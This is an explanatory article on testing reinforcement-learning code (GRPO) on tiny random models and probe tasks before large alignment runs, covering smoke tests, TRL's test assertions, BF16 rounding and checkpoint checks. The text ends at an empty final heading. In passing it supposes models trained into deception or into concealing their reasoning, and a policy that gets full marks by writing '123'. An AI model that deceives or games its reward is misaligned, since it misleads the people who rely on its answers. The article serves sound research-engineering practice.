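# Testing reinforcement-learning code on tiny random models before scaling up in alignment research

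## What is tested, and why reinforcement learning needs it

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by scoring its outputs and making the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of language models use it after the initial training on text, for instance to improve a model's mathematics or tool use. Alignment researchers, who study whether AI systems do what their developers intend, often use it to see whether an unwanted behaviour, such as deception, appears when a model is trained under a particular reward.

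A full run can occupy many processors for days, and a mistake in the code may not show up in the logs. It is therefore sensible to test the same code first on a tiny language model with random weights, then on a small pretrained model with a task where the researcher knows what should happen.

Alignment papers rarely discuss this practice by name. Most of what is in print comes from engineers, in the test suites of training libraries, debugging guides, and a few accounts of runs that went wrong. PyTorch's guide *Things to consider when debugging RL* recommends toy problems with known best scores because they "will reveal any extreme bugs". *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) records a long series of failed and repaired language-model runs on one or a few GPUs, and remarks that the published record consists of the small fraction of runs that worked. The best measurements of how hard faults are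 to detect come from small simulated control tasks, so anyone arguing for the practice in alignment work has to rely on evidence from a neighbouring field.

### One pass through the training loop

The *policy* is the model in training, seen as a rule that gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The running example here is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, a widely used algorithm from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. Verma divides one step of it into six stages, plus a seventh that is easy to forget:

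1. The program draws a batch of prompts.
2. The policy writes several complete responses to each prompt, one token at a time. Each response is a *rollout*. The program also stores the probability that the policy gave to every token it chose. This is by far the slowest stage.
3. The *reward code* turns each rollout into a number. The term covers everything between text and number: the function that extracts the answer, the checker or reward model that judges it, and any scaling.
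4. The program compares each reward with the average of its group. The result is the *advantage*, which sets the direction and size of the update.
5. The training engine runs the policy over the finished rollouts, obtains the current probability of every token and computes a loss.
6. The optimizer changes the weights.
7. The program copies the new weights to the engine that writes the rollouts. Without this copy, the next batch comes from an outdated policy.

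For rollout i with reward rᵢ, the advantage is

```
Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group
```

In Verma's example, the policy answers a mathematics question four times and scores 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1. The update then makes the tokens of the two right answers more likely and those of the two wrong answers less likely. If all four answers had scored the same, every advantage would be zero and the rewards would contribute nothing to the update.

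The advantages enter an objective that the optimizer tries to increase. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, give a general form that covers GRPO and its relatives. For the original GRPO it comes to this:

```
J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ min( ρᵢₜ·Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·Aᵢ ) − β·KL
```

G is the number of rollouts in the group and |oᵢ| is the length of rollout i in tokens. The ratio ρᵢₜ is the current probability of token t divided by the probability stored in stage 2. The clip limits how much the update can gain from moving that ratio outside a band, typically about 20% either side of 1, so that a single batch cannot move the policy far. The last term, the *KL penalty*, discourages the policy from moving away from a fixed reference model, usually a copy of the policy from before RL, and β sets the strength of the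 penalty. Training code minimizes −J, which appears in the logs as "loss".

### Smoke test, sanity run, target run

A *smoke test* is a run of seconds or minutes that checks whether the code runs and updates the model's weights correctly. It usually uses a *tiny random model*, which has the real architecture's code but very small dimensions and untrained weights. The model writes gibberish, but its output still passes through the tokenizer, sampler, reward code, loss and optimizer, so the test can expose many errors. For example, if the weights stay the same after a batch with non-zero advantages, or if the loss counts prompt tokens as part of the response, the code is wrong at any model size. But training a tiny random model provides no evidence about behaviour, because a model with no language or knowledge can't be deceptive or honest.

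The smoke test runs the whole pipeline rather than the model alone because silent bugs can lie outside the model. *torchtest2* (2026), which presents a tool for checking PyTorch models before training, also counts the bugs that such a tool could never reach. In one dataset of 28 reproduced PyTorch bugs, 13 raised an exception and 6 were questions rather than bugs. Of the 9 silent ones, 6 lay outside the model, for example in inputs and labels that the code had shuffled independently. In a second collection, 15 of 18 silent training errors lay outside the model. These are small samples from ordinary deep learning, but RL adds a sampler and a reward function to the code around the model.

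A *sanity run* is a short, real training run on a small pretrained model, for which the researcher writes down the expected result beforehand. It tests whether a model that can already do a little of the task improves with the chosen reward, learning rate and prompt format. A failure is harder to interpret than a failed smoke test, because the task may be too hard for the small model.

Only the *target run*, which trains the model the claim is about, can support the claim. Suppose a paper argues that a certain reward makes a 30-billion-parameter model conceal its reasoning. A half-billion-parameter model that shows no concealment may just lack the ability, and one that shows it may have learned a cruder behavior that looks similar. The small run tests whether the training code can teach a model something. A later section discusses how much a pass at small scale should reassure anyone about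 the large run.

### Why the faults stay silent

Software engineers distinguish crash bugs, which stop the program, hang it or raise an error, from silent bugs, which give no obvious symptom. According to *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026), there is no universal test for silent bugs, because the correct output depends on the operation and its inputs. Testing for them therefore requires knowing the right answer in advance. In RL the right answer is usually unknown, so researchers build tasks where it is known.

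Achiam (2018) wrote in *Spinning Up as a Deep RL Researcher*, a guide published by OpenAI, that "broken RL code almost always fails silently". He meant that the code appears to run fine but the agent never learns, typically because the program uses the wrong equation or sends data to the wrong place. He also warned that an algorithm with a breaking bug will sometimes work in one environment, so he advised testing in more than one.

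Bugs in RL code are hard to notice partly because the policy generates its own training data. In ordinary supervised learning, the examples are fixed, and a bug in the training code does not change them. In RL, if the reward code wrongly marks certain answers as correct, the update makes those answers more likely, the next batch contains more of them, and the reward curve rises just as it would if the policy were learning the intended task.

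Some learners work in spite of a bug. *My Reinforcement Learning Learnings* (2021), a practitioner's account, describes an agent for a strategy game that gathered resources well until it started building new units. Its movement then turned random because the code was shuffling the features for the units' positions at every time step. This symptom hinted at where the bug was, but another bug, a single input feature that the code had failed to normalize, took more than a month to find.

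Gou and Lu (2026), in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often a learning curve reveals silent faults. They trained policies on four simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pendulum, and deliberately corrupted the data passed between the simulator and the trainer. Some runs got stale or zeroed observations, and others got swapped rewards or false episode ends. The corruption ranged from one value to every value. Requiring a minimum improvement over the run caught at most one faulty run in ten when only some values were corrupted, and between a third and a half when all were. Comparing the final score with those of ten clean runs did little better, catching at most 21% of faulty runs when only some values were corrupted.

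Reinforcement learning needs these tests because noise in the final score can hide a bug. On one simulated running-robot task, a single corrupted value changed the final score by a median of 85 points, while the standard deviation between clean runs with different random seeds was 146.

Of 728 corrupted runs that passed both checks on the curve, 723 ended with policies that scored within three standard deviations of the clean ones, or better. Most of these faults therefore hardly matter to someone who only wants a working policy. They matter more to a researcher who reports the logged numbers or compares two training conditions, because faults in the reward or the logging changed the numbers while the policy still worked. This tolerance of faults may also not carry over to language models. Gou and Lu caution that it may not hold where rewards are sparse, and a single right-or-wrong mark at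 the end of a long response is a very sparse reward.

### Why the loss can be zero while the model learns

OpenAI's *Part 3*, a tutorial on policy optimization, gives two reasons not to look first at the loss, as anyone who has trained a model on labelled data would. First, an ordinary loss is an average over fixed data, but here the data depend on the weights being optimized. Second, the value of the loss does not measure performance, even approximately. The loss is useful only because its gradient, at the current weights and on fresh data, points in the direction that improves performance.

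In GRPO, for example, the loss at the first update is 0 whatever the rewards were, if the policy starts as an exact copy of the reference model. The policy has not changed since it generated the rollouts, so the current and stored probabilities are equal and every ratio ρ is 1. (In practice the sampling and training engines can give slightly different probabilities under the same weights, a *training-inference mismatch* that this example ignores for now.) The sum over tokens then adds Aᵢ once per token, and dividing by length leaves Aᵢ. The reward part of J is therefore the average advantage in the group, which is zero because advantages are measured from the group's mean and add up to zero. The KL term is also zero because the policy and the reference model are identical.

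The gradient need not be. Leaving out the KL term, the formula that Fontana and colleagues derive becomes, at this first step,

```
∇J = (1/G) Σᵢ Aᵢ · (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ ∇ log π(token t of rollout i)
```

where π is the policy's probability and ∇ the derivative with respect to the weights. The advantages still add up to zero, but each now multiplies a different vector, because the rollouts contain different tokens.

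Suppose a policy can answer only "A" or "B", each with probability one half. It samples one A, which earns a reward of 1, and one B, which earns 0. The advantages are +1 and −1, so the reward part of the objective is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. As the raw score from which the model computes A's probability increases, the log-probability of A rises at a rate of 0.5 and that of B falls at the same rate. The gradient is therefore (1 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.5))/2 = 0.5, and the update makes A more likely even though the loss is exactly zero.

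If the program makes only one update per batch, this happens at every step, not just the first. The *TRL documentation*, which covers a popular open-source training library from Hugging Face, gives the ratio in that case as a probability divided by a copy of itself through which no gradient flows, so the ratio always equals 1 but its derivative is not zero.

A logged loss of zero regularly alarms people. In a forum thread titled *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, a user posted the log of a run of about nine hours in May 2025. The loss was 0.0 at every logged step, and the user asked whether the model had trained at all. It had, because the gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient, stayed between roughly 0.07 and 0.12 throughout. A reply multiplied the final KL value, 0.00055, by the library's default β of 0.04 and got 0.000022, almost exactly the loss printed at the end of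 the run. Only the KL term was left in the loss, and it was probably so small that the log rounded it to zero.

A first loss of zero does not prove that the code works, because the loss is also zero when all rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. Some correct implementations also start with a nonzero loss. The cancellation to zero depends on dividing each rollout's loss by the rollout's length. A variant called Dr. GRPO gives every token the same weight, so its first loss depends on whether the better rollouts happened to be longer. A smoke test that requires a first loss of zero would reject correct code for that variant. It is safer to check the gradient norm and the change in the weights on a batch whose rewards differ.

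The loss can look plausible even when the code has a worse fault. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a line in TRL's GRPO code that, during a correction to the KL term, replaced each token's ratio with an average over the whole sequence. By Bajaj's account, the loss fell and the policy seemed to improve while the gradients were wrong, until a contributor compared the code with DeepSeek's specification. Bajaj concludes that no measurement during training could have caught the fault without such a comparison. That may be right, but a test on a model of any size would have revealed the fault within seconds by comparing the program's output with ratios worked out by hand for two short rollouts.

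### How a bug passes for an alignment result

In most machine-learning work, someone notices a serious bug because it lowers a familiar benchmark score. Alignment experiments often lack this check, because the researcher is looking for strange behaviour and has no established figure for how much of it to expect.

A team might want to know whether training on a harmless-looking reward produces deception. If a bug in the answer checker gives full reward to any confident statement, true or false, the policy learns to assert falsehoods with confidence, and the team reports that "training produced deception". The transcripts are genuine, but the causal claim is false because the code used a different reward from the one the team describes in its paper. Something similar happened at OpenAI in 2019, when a bug reversed the sign of a reward.

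A faulty log can also make a failed run look successful. When Gou and Lu replaced every reward with zero, the pendulum task's log showed a return of 0, which is the best possible score on that task. The policies' true scores were between −1,196 and −1,639. Many alignment experiments compare two arms, and Gou and Lu point out that a fault like this in only one arm would look like a difference between methods.

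Null results are at least as vulnerable. In Verma's first run, the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps. The model could not yet do the task, so every rollout in every group failed and the advantages were all zero. The loss still moved and the dashboard showed activity. Verma writes that "flat reward" and "stable training" look identical for a while. A broken answer extractor that marks everything wrong would produce the same flat reward. If the experiment had been about deception, the seemingly honest summary would have been that training did not produce it, even though the reward had given the model nothing to learn from.

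Documented cases of a published alignment finding that later turned out to be a training bug are hard to find. Such errors may be rare, or few people may rerun the experiments, and there isn't enough evidence to tell which. The nearest first-hand account is Matthew Rahtz's *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018), which describes rebuilding a system that learned its reward from human preferences. Rahtz tells readers to expect to get stuck for several weeks at a time, and to investigate whenever a result confuses them, even slightly.

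## Building a tiny random model and running the whole pipeline on it

A researcher can make a tiny random model in minutes, without any training. Transformers, the Hugging Face model library that TRL is built on, constructs a model from a *configuration*, a short file of dimensions and settings. The researcher can then reduce the dimensions and leave the weights random.

Bekman and Foreman (2024), in *Faster debug and development with tiny models, tokenizers and datasets*, advise using a tiny random model for everything except testing a model's quality, mainly because a large model can take minutes to load after every edit. They add that most debuggers can follow only one process, while a large model often needs several.

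Quality here includes numerical correctness. Hugging Face's *Writing model tests*, the guide for people who add models to Transformers, calls tiny models a last resort for tests that compare a model's output with known values. It allows them only when the smallest real checkpoint needs more than about 24 GB of GPU memory. A slightly wrong attention formula makes a pretrained model's sensible output worse, but a model with random weights produces gibberish whether or not the formula is right.

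### The recipe

1. Load the target model's configuration without its weights. This works on a laptop even for BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters.
2. Reduce the width (the length of the vector that represents each token), the number of layers and the number of attention heads. The heads can't outnumber the width, and usually have to divide it evenly.
3. Build the model with the target's own architecture class, the library code that defines how its layers fit together. A tiny GPT-2 is a poor test of code that will train a Qwen model.
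4. Keep the target's tokenizer, or cut its vocabulary to a few thousand tokens.
5. Fix the random seed before drawing the weights, so that anyone who runs the script gets the same model.
6. Cut the dataset to a few dozen records.
7. Store the build script next to the model, because someone will need a slightly different version later.

For a small Qwen2.5 model, the first five steps look like this in Python:

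```
name = "Qwen/Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct"
tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)
config = AutoConfig.from_pretrained(name)
config.update(dict(
    hidden_size=8, intermediate_size=32, num_hidden_layers=2,
    num_attention_heads=4, num_key_value_heads=2,
    layer_types=["full_attention"] * 2,   # one entry per layer
))
set_seed(42)
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_config(config, dtype=torch.float32)
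model.save_pretrained("tiny-qwen")
tokenizer.save_pretrained("tiny-qwen")
```

Settings that barely affect the model's size but determine which code runs should stay unchanged. The tiny-random collection, which has over a hundred tiny models for debugging, includes one based on Inkling, a Thinking Machines model that accepts text, images and sound. Its build script cuts the width to 8 and the number of layers to 2, but keeps the settings that the fast GPU routines depend on. It also gives the two layers different types of attention (one over a limited window of text, the other over all of it) and different feed-forward blocks (one ordinary, the other a *mixture of experts*, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks). If the layers were identical, half of this code would never run.

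Hugging Face's *tiny-mimo-v2-flash* still has 2.34 billion parameters because it keeps half the width of its 300-billion-parameter original, a quarter of the experts, and the full size of each attention head. That may suit people who maintain the architecture's code, but an RL smoke test can usually run on a model a thousandth that size.

Choosing the dataset takes the same care. For one of their test datasets, Bekman and Foreman picked records by hand to include longer and shorter texts, some with images and some without, and one record with neither text nor an image. In RL, testing on the longest prompt, a prompt with no reference answer, and a prompt in an unusual script will probably expose more errors than testing on the first fifty rows.

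### The vocabulary is most of the model

Every token in the vocabulary has its own row in the embedding table, which converts tokens into vectors. The table's size is the vocabulary multiplied by the width:

```
150,000 tokens × width 8 = 1,200,000 parameters
  1,000 tokens × width 8 =     8,000 parameters
```

The two layers in the script above add only about 2,000 parameters. Many models have a second table of the same size, which converts the final vector into a score for every token. Others *tie* the two, using one table for both jobs. The tiny Inkling has two tables of 201,024 rows, which take up 6.4 MB of its 7.3 MB file at two bytes per parameter. The tiny Qwen2 policy in TRL's tests, Hugging Face's *tiny-Qwen2ForCausalLM-2.5*, has 2.43 million parameters, about as many as two tables for a Qwen vocabulary contain at width 8.

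Bekman and Foreman had to cut the vocabulary as well as the layers to make a tiny version of mT5-small, a translation-style model with an unusually large vocabulary of 250,000 tokens. The original file was 1.2 GB. Cutting the layers and widths reduced it to 126 MB, and storing each number in 16 bits instead of 32 halved that. Cutting the vocabulary then reduced it to 3.34 MB.

Cutting a vocabulary can break the code, though. GPT-2's end-of-text token is the last entry in its vocabulary, so keeping only the first 5,000 entries removed it, and the code failed until Bekman and Foreman put it back by hand. A better reason to leave the tokenizer alone in RL is that the chat format, the stop token and the text that the reward code reads all depend on it. According to Hugging Face's *Tiny model generation*, TRL's build scripts combine random weights with a real tokenizer, and shared helper functions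 do a quick trial run and print how the tiny configuration differs from the original. A model with two million parameters is small enough for almost any purpose.

A tiny random model with a large vocabulary rarely tests the code for rollouts that end early, which has to exclude the padding after the end token from the loss. A random policy gives every token roughly the same probability, so with a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, it picks the end token about once in 150,000 tries. If rollouts have at most 8 tokens, only about one in 19,000 contains the end token, and the rest run to the length limit. The simplest fix is to insert a hand-written rollout that ends after three tokens.

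### What TRL's GRPO test does

The 2025 version of Hugging Face's test file for the GRPO trainer contains a short test that runs the whole training loop. The policy is the tiny Qwen2 model. The reward comes from a second tiny random model, with 2.44 million parameters, which gives each text an arbitrary number. The prompts come from the "zen" dataset, which has 266 rows according to Hugging Face's *trl internal testing*. The trainer samples three rollouts per prompt, with at most 8 tokens each, and uses a learning rate of 0.1. According to comments in the file, the high learning rate speeds up the test, and the small rollout count and token limit save memory. Memory can still run out at this scale. *Fix OOM in CI by reducing batch size in GRPO/RLOO VLM tests* (albertvillanova, 2026) cut the batch size from 3 to 1 in the tests for models that also take images.

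The random reward model is a sensible choice. A mathematics checker would score every rollout of a random policy 0, so even correct code would leave the weights unchanged and fail the test. A random reward model gives different texts slightly different scores, so there is nearly always something to update on. (A random model can also learn certain simple rewards, which makes stronger tests possible.)

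The test copies every parameter, trains, and then makes two assertions:

- The last entry in the log contains a training loss.
- No parameter is identical to its earlier copy. (A "parameter" here is a whole table or matrix of weights.)

If the program reaches the assertions, it has run without crashing, which normally rules out mismatched tensor shapes, a missing dataset column or a reward function that returns too few scores. The first assertion adds little, because even a loss of zero is normal in GRPO. The second is more useful because it prints the name of any parameter that was frozen by mistake, never passed to the optimizer, or cut off from the loss by a broken link in the computation. Weight decay should be off during this test because it shrinks all weights a little at every step, so it can change a weight whose gradient is zero.

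Both assertions still pass if the code has a sign error. If it multiplies every advantage by −1, for example, the policy learns to do badly, but every parameter still changes. The assertions also pass if the reward function scores the wrong text, the loss counts prompt tokens, or the policy never improves.

Both assertions can pass even if the run has collapsed. Suppose the last update turns all the weights into NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid calculation such as zero divided by zero). The log still contains a loss, even if it is also NaN, and every parameter counts as changed because NaN is by definition unequal to everything, including itself. A third, one-line assertion can catch this by checking that the loss and all weights are finite.

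Even within Hugging Face's TRL, some tests apply the changed-parameter check more strictly than others. The test for direct preference optimization, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse responses, uses a learning rate of 0.9 and skips parameters whose values add up to zero, so that it ignores biases that start at zero. A test for proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older algorithm from which GRPO derives, checks the critic, a second model that estimates the baseline. It stops checking as soon as it finds one weight that has changed, so a critic with all but one of its layers frozen would pass.

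Mixture-of-experts models cause the opposite problem, because in a run of a few steps the router may send no tokens to some experts, and correct code then leaves them unchanged. For these models, *Writing model tests* provides a switch that turns off a related check that every parameter receives a gradient. It would be safer to exempt only the experts that received no tokens.

One tiny model may also miss some cases. TRL's developers test their output-layer code on two, one with tied embedding tables and one without. A reviewer at Hugging Face mixed up the two models when he asked for a comment identifying them.

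### Small tests with answers worked out by hand

Silent bugs can only be found by comparing the code's output with a known right answer, so the same TRL file also contains *unit tests*, which run one function at a time on an input small enough that you can work out the answer by hand. These tests need no model, and they catch mistakes that the two assertions above can't.

One test pairs the rows (10, 11), (20, 21) and (30, 31) with the labels 1, 2 and 3, shuffles them, and checks that each row still has its label. Shuffling rows and labels independently is one of the silent bugs in *torchtest2*. In GRPO, it would attach one rollout's advantage to another rollout's tokens. Training would run and every parameter would change, but the policy would learn noise.

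Another group of tests covers the sampler, which must repeat each prompt so that all rollouts in a group come from the same prompt. With seven prompts and two repetitions, the output must contain fourteen entries, with the copies of each prompt next to each other. With seven prompts in batches of two, the sampler must drop one prompt, and the test checks that the reported length accounts for the dropped prompt.

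The mask tests check how the code handles padding. TRL can train only on the tokens the policy was most uncertain about. One test supplies twelve uncertainty values, and the two highest, 1.1 and 1.2, belong to padding. The function should select the top fifth of the ten real tokens, which are the two with values 0.9 and 1.0. If it failed to exclude padding, it would select 1.1 and 1.2 instead, and the training log would look normal.

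Most alignment experiments add a custom step to the pipeline, and any such step should have a test like this. Four made-up rollouts with known rewards are usually enough.

### January 2026: "Parameter has not changed"

At the start of 2026, TRL's automatic tests began to fail with the message "Parameter has not changed". The cause was a new default in version 5 of Transformers. Earlier versions loaded a model's weights in *float32*, which uses 32 bits per number, unless the user chose another format. Version 5 loads them in the format used in the model's file, which for the tiny Qwen2 policy is *BF16*, with 16 bits per number.

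BF16 covers the same range of sizes as float32 but keeps only 7 bits for the fraction. Between 1 and 2 it therefore has just 128 evenly spaced values, 1/128 apart. Adding a small update to a weight of 1.0 works out as follows:

```
exact sum                  1.001
nearest BF16 values        1.0  and  1.0078125
midpoint between them      1.00390625
stored result              1.0
```

Rounding erases the update. *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (Dirhoussi, Gallouédec et al., 2026) shows the same sum, with the same result, in three lines of PyTorch. The lost updates don't add up over time either, because the program rounds after every step. A thousand updates of 0.001 leave the weight at exactly 1.0, whereas in float32 they would take it to about 2.0.

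The gaps are narrower around smaller numbers. Near 0.01 they are about 0.00006, so an update of 0.001 still changes the weight. Large weights are therefore most at risk of losing updates, such as the scale factors in normalization layers, which usually start at 1.0.

Hugging Face's *Hotfix* (2026), merged on 6 January, made float32 the default for tests on tiny models. The tiny model had therefore exposed the effect of the change almost three weeks before the final release of version 5, which Hugging Face's *release notes* (2026) date to 26 January. The script above specifies float32 for the same reason.

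However, rounding of the weight updates doesn't fully explain the failure if the failing tests used a learning rate of 0.1. Adam, the usual optimizer, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, whatever the size of the gradient. A step of 0.1 is about thirteen times the gap above 1.0, so it shouldn't have been rounded away. Perhaps the reward model's scores, if they were also in BF16, rounded to the same number within each group, which would make all the advantages zero. Or steps up and down may have returned a weight to exactly its old value, which is much more likely when the representable values are far apart. The fix suggests that precision was the cause but doesn't show how it made the tests fail.

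At the learning rates of real runs, the simple explanation is enough. With a rate of 0.000001, any BF16 weight larger than about 0.0005 can't move at all. Dirhoussi and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small pretrained model, to give the shortest possible answers. The following three runs all used BF16 for sampling and for the main calculations in training, and differed in how they stored the weights and in the learning rate:

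| Stored weights | Learning rate | Learned the task? |
|---|---|---|
| float32 | 0.000001 | yes |
| BF16 | 0.000001 | no |
| BF16 | 0.00001 | yes |

The first two rows differ only in storage, so lost updates are the obvious suspect. (The article is mainly about another problem, precision differences between the sampler and the trainer.)

The January failure was a false alarm about disconnected parameters, which the test was meant to find, but a fair warning that BF16 training can lose updates. The hotfix changed the tests, but someone who loads a BF16 policy under the new default without setting the precision may still lose most of the updates. NVIDIA's own training software avoids this by storing weights in float32 unless the user chooses otherwise, and according to its documentation, the only drawback is higher memory use. That matters on a large run, though, and a proposed change to Hugging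 Face's asynchronous GRPO trainer would switch from float32 to the file's own format to avoid running out of memory.

The standard TRL test is also unlikely to catch this problem. Its learning rate is 100,000 times the one in the first two rows above, and it counts a table of a million weights as changed if a single weight has changed. A second smoke test can use the precision and learning rate of the target run and report the fraction of weights in each parameter that changed. If that fraction is close to zero in the large weights, the target run will have the same problem.

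Lost precision can also show up before any update. verl-omni's *Common Pitfalls* describes a case from image-generation training where the average probability ratio at the first step was 0.99996 when it should have been 1.

### Comparing the run with itself

Four more checks fit into the same few minutes. Each compares two runs that should agree, so it doesn't require knowing the right answer in advance, but it misses errors present in both runs.

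The **fixed-seed repeat** should come first, because the other comparisons mean little if two identical runs differ. This means running the smoke test twice with the same seed on the same machine and comparing the rollouts token by token, then the rewards and the losses. If they differ, the next step is to look for a source of randomness that the seed doesn't control. This is often the sampling engine, which may keep its own random state. Some GPU routines also add numbers in a varying order, which can change the last digits of the loss. That difference may be harmless, but it can grow until a different token is chosen.

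The next test is to change the seed and check that the rollouts change. Another is to compare the rollouts within one group. If every process starts from the same seed, these supposedly independent rollouts can be copies of each other, in which case their rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing.

Tests can't expect outputs to match exactly across different machines. *Writing model tests* explains how developers can register separate expected outputs for different generations of GPU, and warns that in a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny numerical difference can send a token to a different expert and change the text.

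A save-and-reload test loads the saved copy of the trained tiny model in a new process, feeds both copies the same tokens and compares the scores they give to every possible next token. With the same precision on the same machine, the scores should match. If the loader can't find a weight under the expected name, it may fill the gap with random numbers and print only a warning. Comparing generated text by eye won't catch this, because one random model's gibberish looks much like another's. Weights can also be missing from the saved file. According to the tiny Inkling's build script, Transformers ignores the model's extra prediction layers when it loads the file, so the script has to write them separately.

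**Resume from a checkpoint.** Train for four steps without a break. Then train for two steps, save, stop the program, restart it and train for two more. Steps three and four should have the same rollouts, losses and final weights in both runs. For that, the checkpoint has to contain more than the policy:

- the optimizer's running averages of past gradients;
- the position in the learning-rate schedule;
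- the position in the dataset;
- the state of every random-number generator;
- the reference model for the KL penalty, or a fixed path to it.

The last item is easy to get wrong. If the restarted program uses the current policy as its new reference, the KL penalty drops to zero and the policy can drift further than the experiment allows. The error is easy to miss because the log shows only a low KL value, which looks normal. This mistake would ruin a study of whether a KL penalty prevents some unwanted behaviour. Losing the running averages does less lasting harm, but it makes the first updates after a restart differ from those of an uninterrupted run.

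To test multi-process training, researchers can compute the loss and gradient norm for a batch of stored rollouts on one process, then split the same batch between two processes and compare the results. The rollouts need to be stored because two processes would sample different text. The results should agree within a small tolerance, since adding numbers in a different order changes the rounding.

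When a GRPO group is split across processes, a bug can make each process subtract its own mean reward instead of the group's. Suppose four rollouts in a group earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, with the two good rollouts on the first process and the two bad ones on the second. With this bug, all four advantages are zero, so the program discards the group's reward signal without raising an error. The test batch should therefore have rewards that differ between the processes but not within them.

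Averages go wrong in a similar way when the objective gives every token equal weight. If one process has 8 response tokens with an average loss of 1.0, and the other has 2 with an average loss of 0, the true average is 0.8, but averaging the two processes' results gives 0.5. The same mistake can arise on a single GPU through *gradient accumulation*, in which the program splits a batch that is too large for memory and processes the parts in turn. *Tests for gradient accumulation* (2025) is an open request in verl, a widely used RL library, for a test that the loss is the same with and without accumulation, for every averaging method the library offers.

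*Testing a New Model for Transformers v5*, from the training framework VeOmni, describes a more complete version of the comparison. The test briefly trains toy configurations with the work divided among processors in several ways, and fails if the loss or gradient norm differs between runs by more than a set tolerance. An alignment team with two GPUs can do much the same in an afternoon, and should repeat it whenever it changes the number of processes or how the loss is averaged.

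## Checking the learning update on tasks with known answers

A smoke test can pass even if every weight moves in the wrong direction. To check the direction, researchers train on *probe tasks*, which are simple enough that anyone can work out the correct result beforehand. Andy Jones described five of them in a blog post on debugging RL. *Gym debugging enviroments from Andy Jones's blog*, by tsvikas, implements them in a short Python file that quotes Jones's explanations. Jones recommends testing new RL code on tasks that "do localise errors". The usual advice is to start with a small standard task, such as balancing a pole on a cart, but Jones objects that a poor score on such a task doesn't show what caused it.

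### Five probes and what each failure means

Jones wrote the probes for agents that train two networks, the policy and a *value network* (the critic in PPO), which predicts how much reward is still to come.

1. *Constant reward.* There is one observation, one action and one step, and the reward is always 1. The value network should learn to predict 1. If it doesn't, the fault is in the value loss or the optimizer.
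2. *Reward that depends on the observation.* Observation 0 earns 0 and observation 1 earns 1. A network can learn a constant by adjusting a single bias, but here the input has to affect the output. A failure points to backpropagation, the step that carries the gradient back through the network.
3. *Delayed reward.* The episode has two steps, and only the second earns a reward of 1. The value of the first step should be 1 times the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that shrinks later rewards. If the network learns some other value, the discounting is wrong.
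4. *Reward that depends on the action.* One action earns 0 and the other 1. This is the first probe that trains the policy. If the policy doesn't learn to pick the better action, the fault is in the advantages, the policy loss or the policy update. Jones points out that it is easy to work out all three by hand and compare them with the program's values.
5. *Reward that depends on both.* The right action for observation 0 is the wrong one for observation 1, so the two networks have to work together. If the value network fails only here, the code is probably training it on outdated data.

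The order matters, because a failure narrows the search only if the earlier probes passed.

*Debugging Reinforcement Learning*, part of the documentation for the open-source RL library AgileRL, offers ready-made versions of the probes and functions that train an agent on each one and check what it learned. The source code in AgileRL's *Probe Environments* stores the correct values with each task, for example 0.99 and 1.0 for the two steps of the delayed-reward probe. In the single-agent examples, each check takes between 1,000 and 5,000 learning steps. For the last probe, AgileRL lists more possible causes of failure than Jones does, including the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). Including them is reasonable, since correct code can fail any of these probes if the learning rate is much too low.

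GRPO uses the group's mean reward as its baseline instead of a value network. PPO therefore needs all five probes, but only the two that train the policy apply to GRPO.

### The same idea with text

AgileRL also has four probes for language models. In the simplest, the prompt never changes and the policy has to write one particular digit. In the second, the prompt is a digit d and the answer is (d mod 3) + 1, so the policy has to read the prompt. The third is harder because the prompt has two digits, which the policy has to add before applying the same formula. In all three, a right answer gets a reward of +1 and a wrong one gets −1.

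The last probe takes several turns. The policy moves along a line towards a target by writing 1 for left, 2 for stay and 3 for right. Only the first message contains the target, so if the program drops earlier messages from the prompt, the policy has no information about where to go.

The single-turn rewards accept any text that contains the target digit. When the answer depends on the prompt, it is always 1, 2 or 3, so a policy that always writes "123" gets full marks whatever the prompt. Some of AgileRL's scripts also measure exact matches, which would reveal this. The pass mark should also take into account policies that always give the same answer. If the input digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, the answer is 1 in four cases out of ten, so a policy that always writes "1" is right 40% of the time.

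These probes suit a small pretrained model or a model with a vocabulary of a few dozen tokens, because a tiny random model with a full vocabulary will almost never output the correct digit.

### Why a random model cannot learn a real task

GRPO can learn from a group only if the rewards in it differ. Suppose the reward is 1 or 0 and each rollout succeeds with probability p. All G rollouts in the group succeed with probability p^G, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance that the group gives the policy anything to learn from is therefore

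```
1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G
```

With groups of eight, this gives:

| Chance that one rollout succeeds | Chance that the group is useful |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.992 |
| 0.001 | 0.008 |
| 1 in 150,000 | 0.00005 |

The last row describes a random model that has to pick one right token from a vocabulary of 150,000. Only about one group in 19,000 is useful, so a run with 64 groups per step would get a useful group about once every 300 steps. Larger groups don't help much, because at such low success rates a group of 64 is about eight times as likely to be useful as a group of 8 but needs eight times as many rollouts.

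So the code may still be correct even if a tiny random model learns nothing from arithmetic problems. By the same formula, a task that the policy solves 99.9% of the time is as useless as one it solves 0.1% of the time.

The success rate has to be the rate for a single prompt, because a model that always solves half of the prompts and never solves the rest averages a success rate of 0.5 but produces no useful groups.

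### Rewards that a random model can learn

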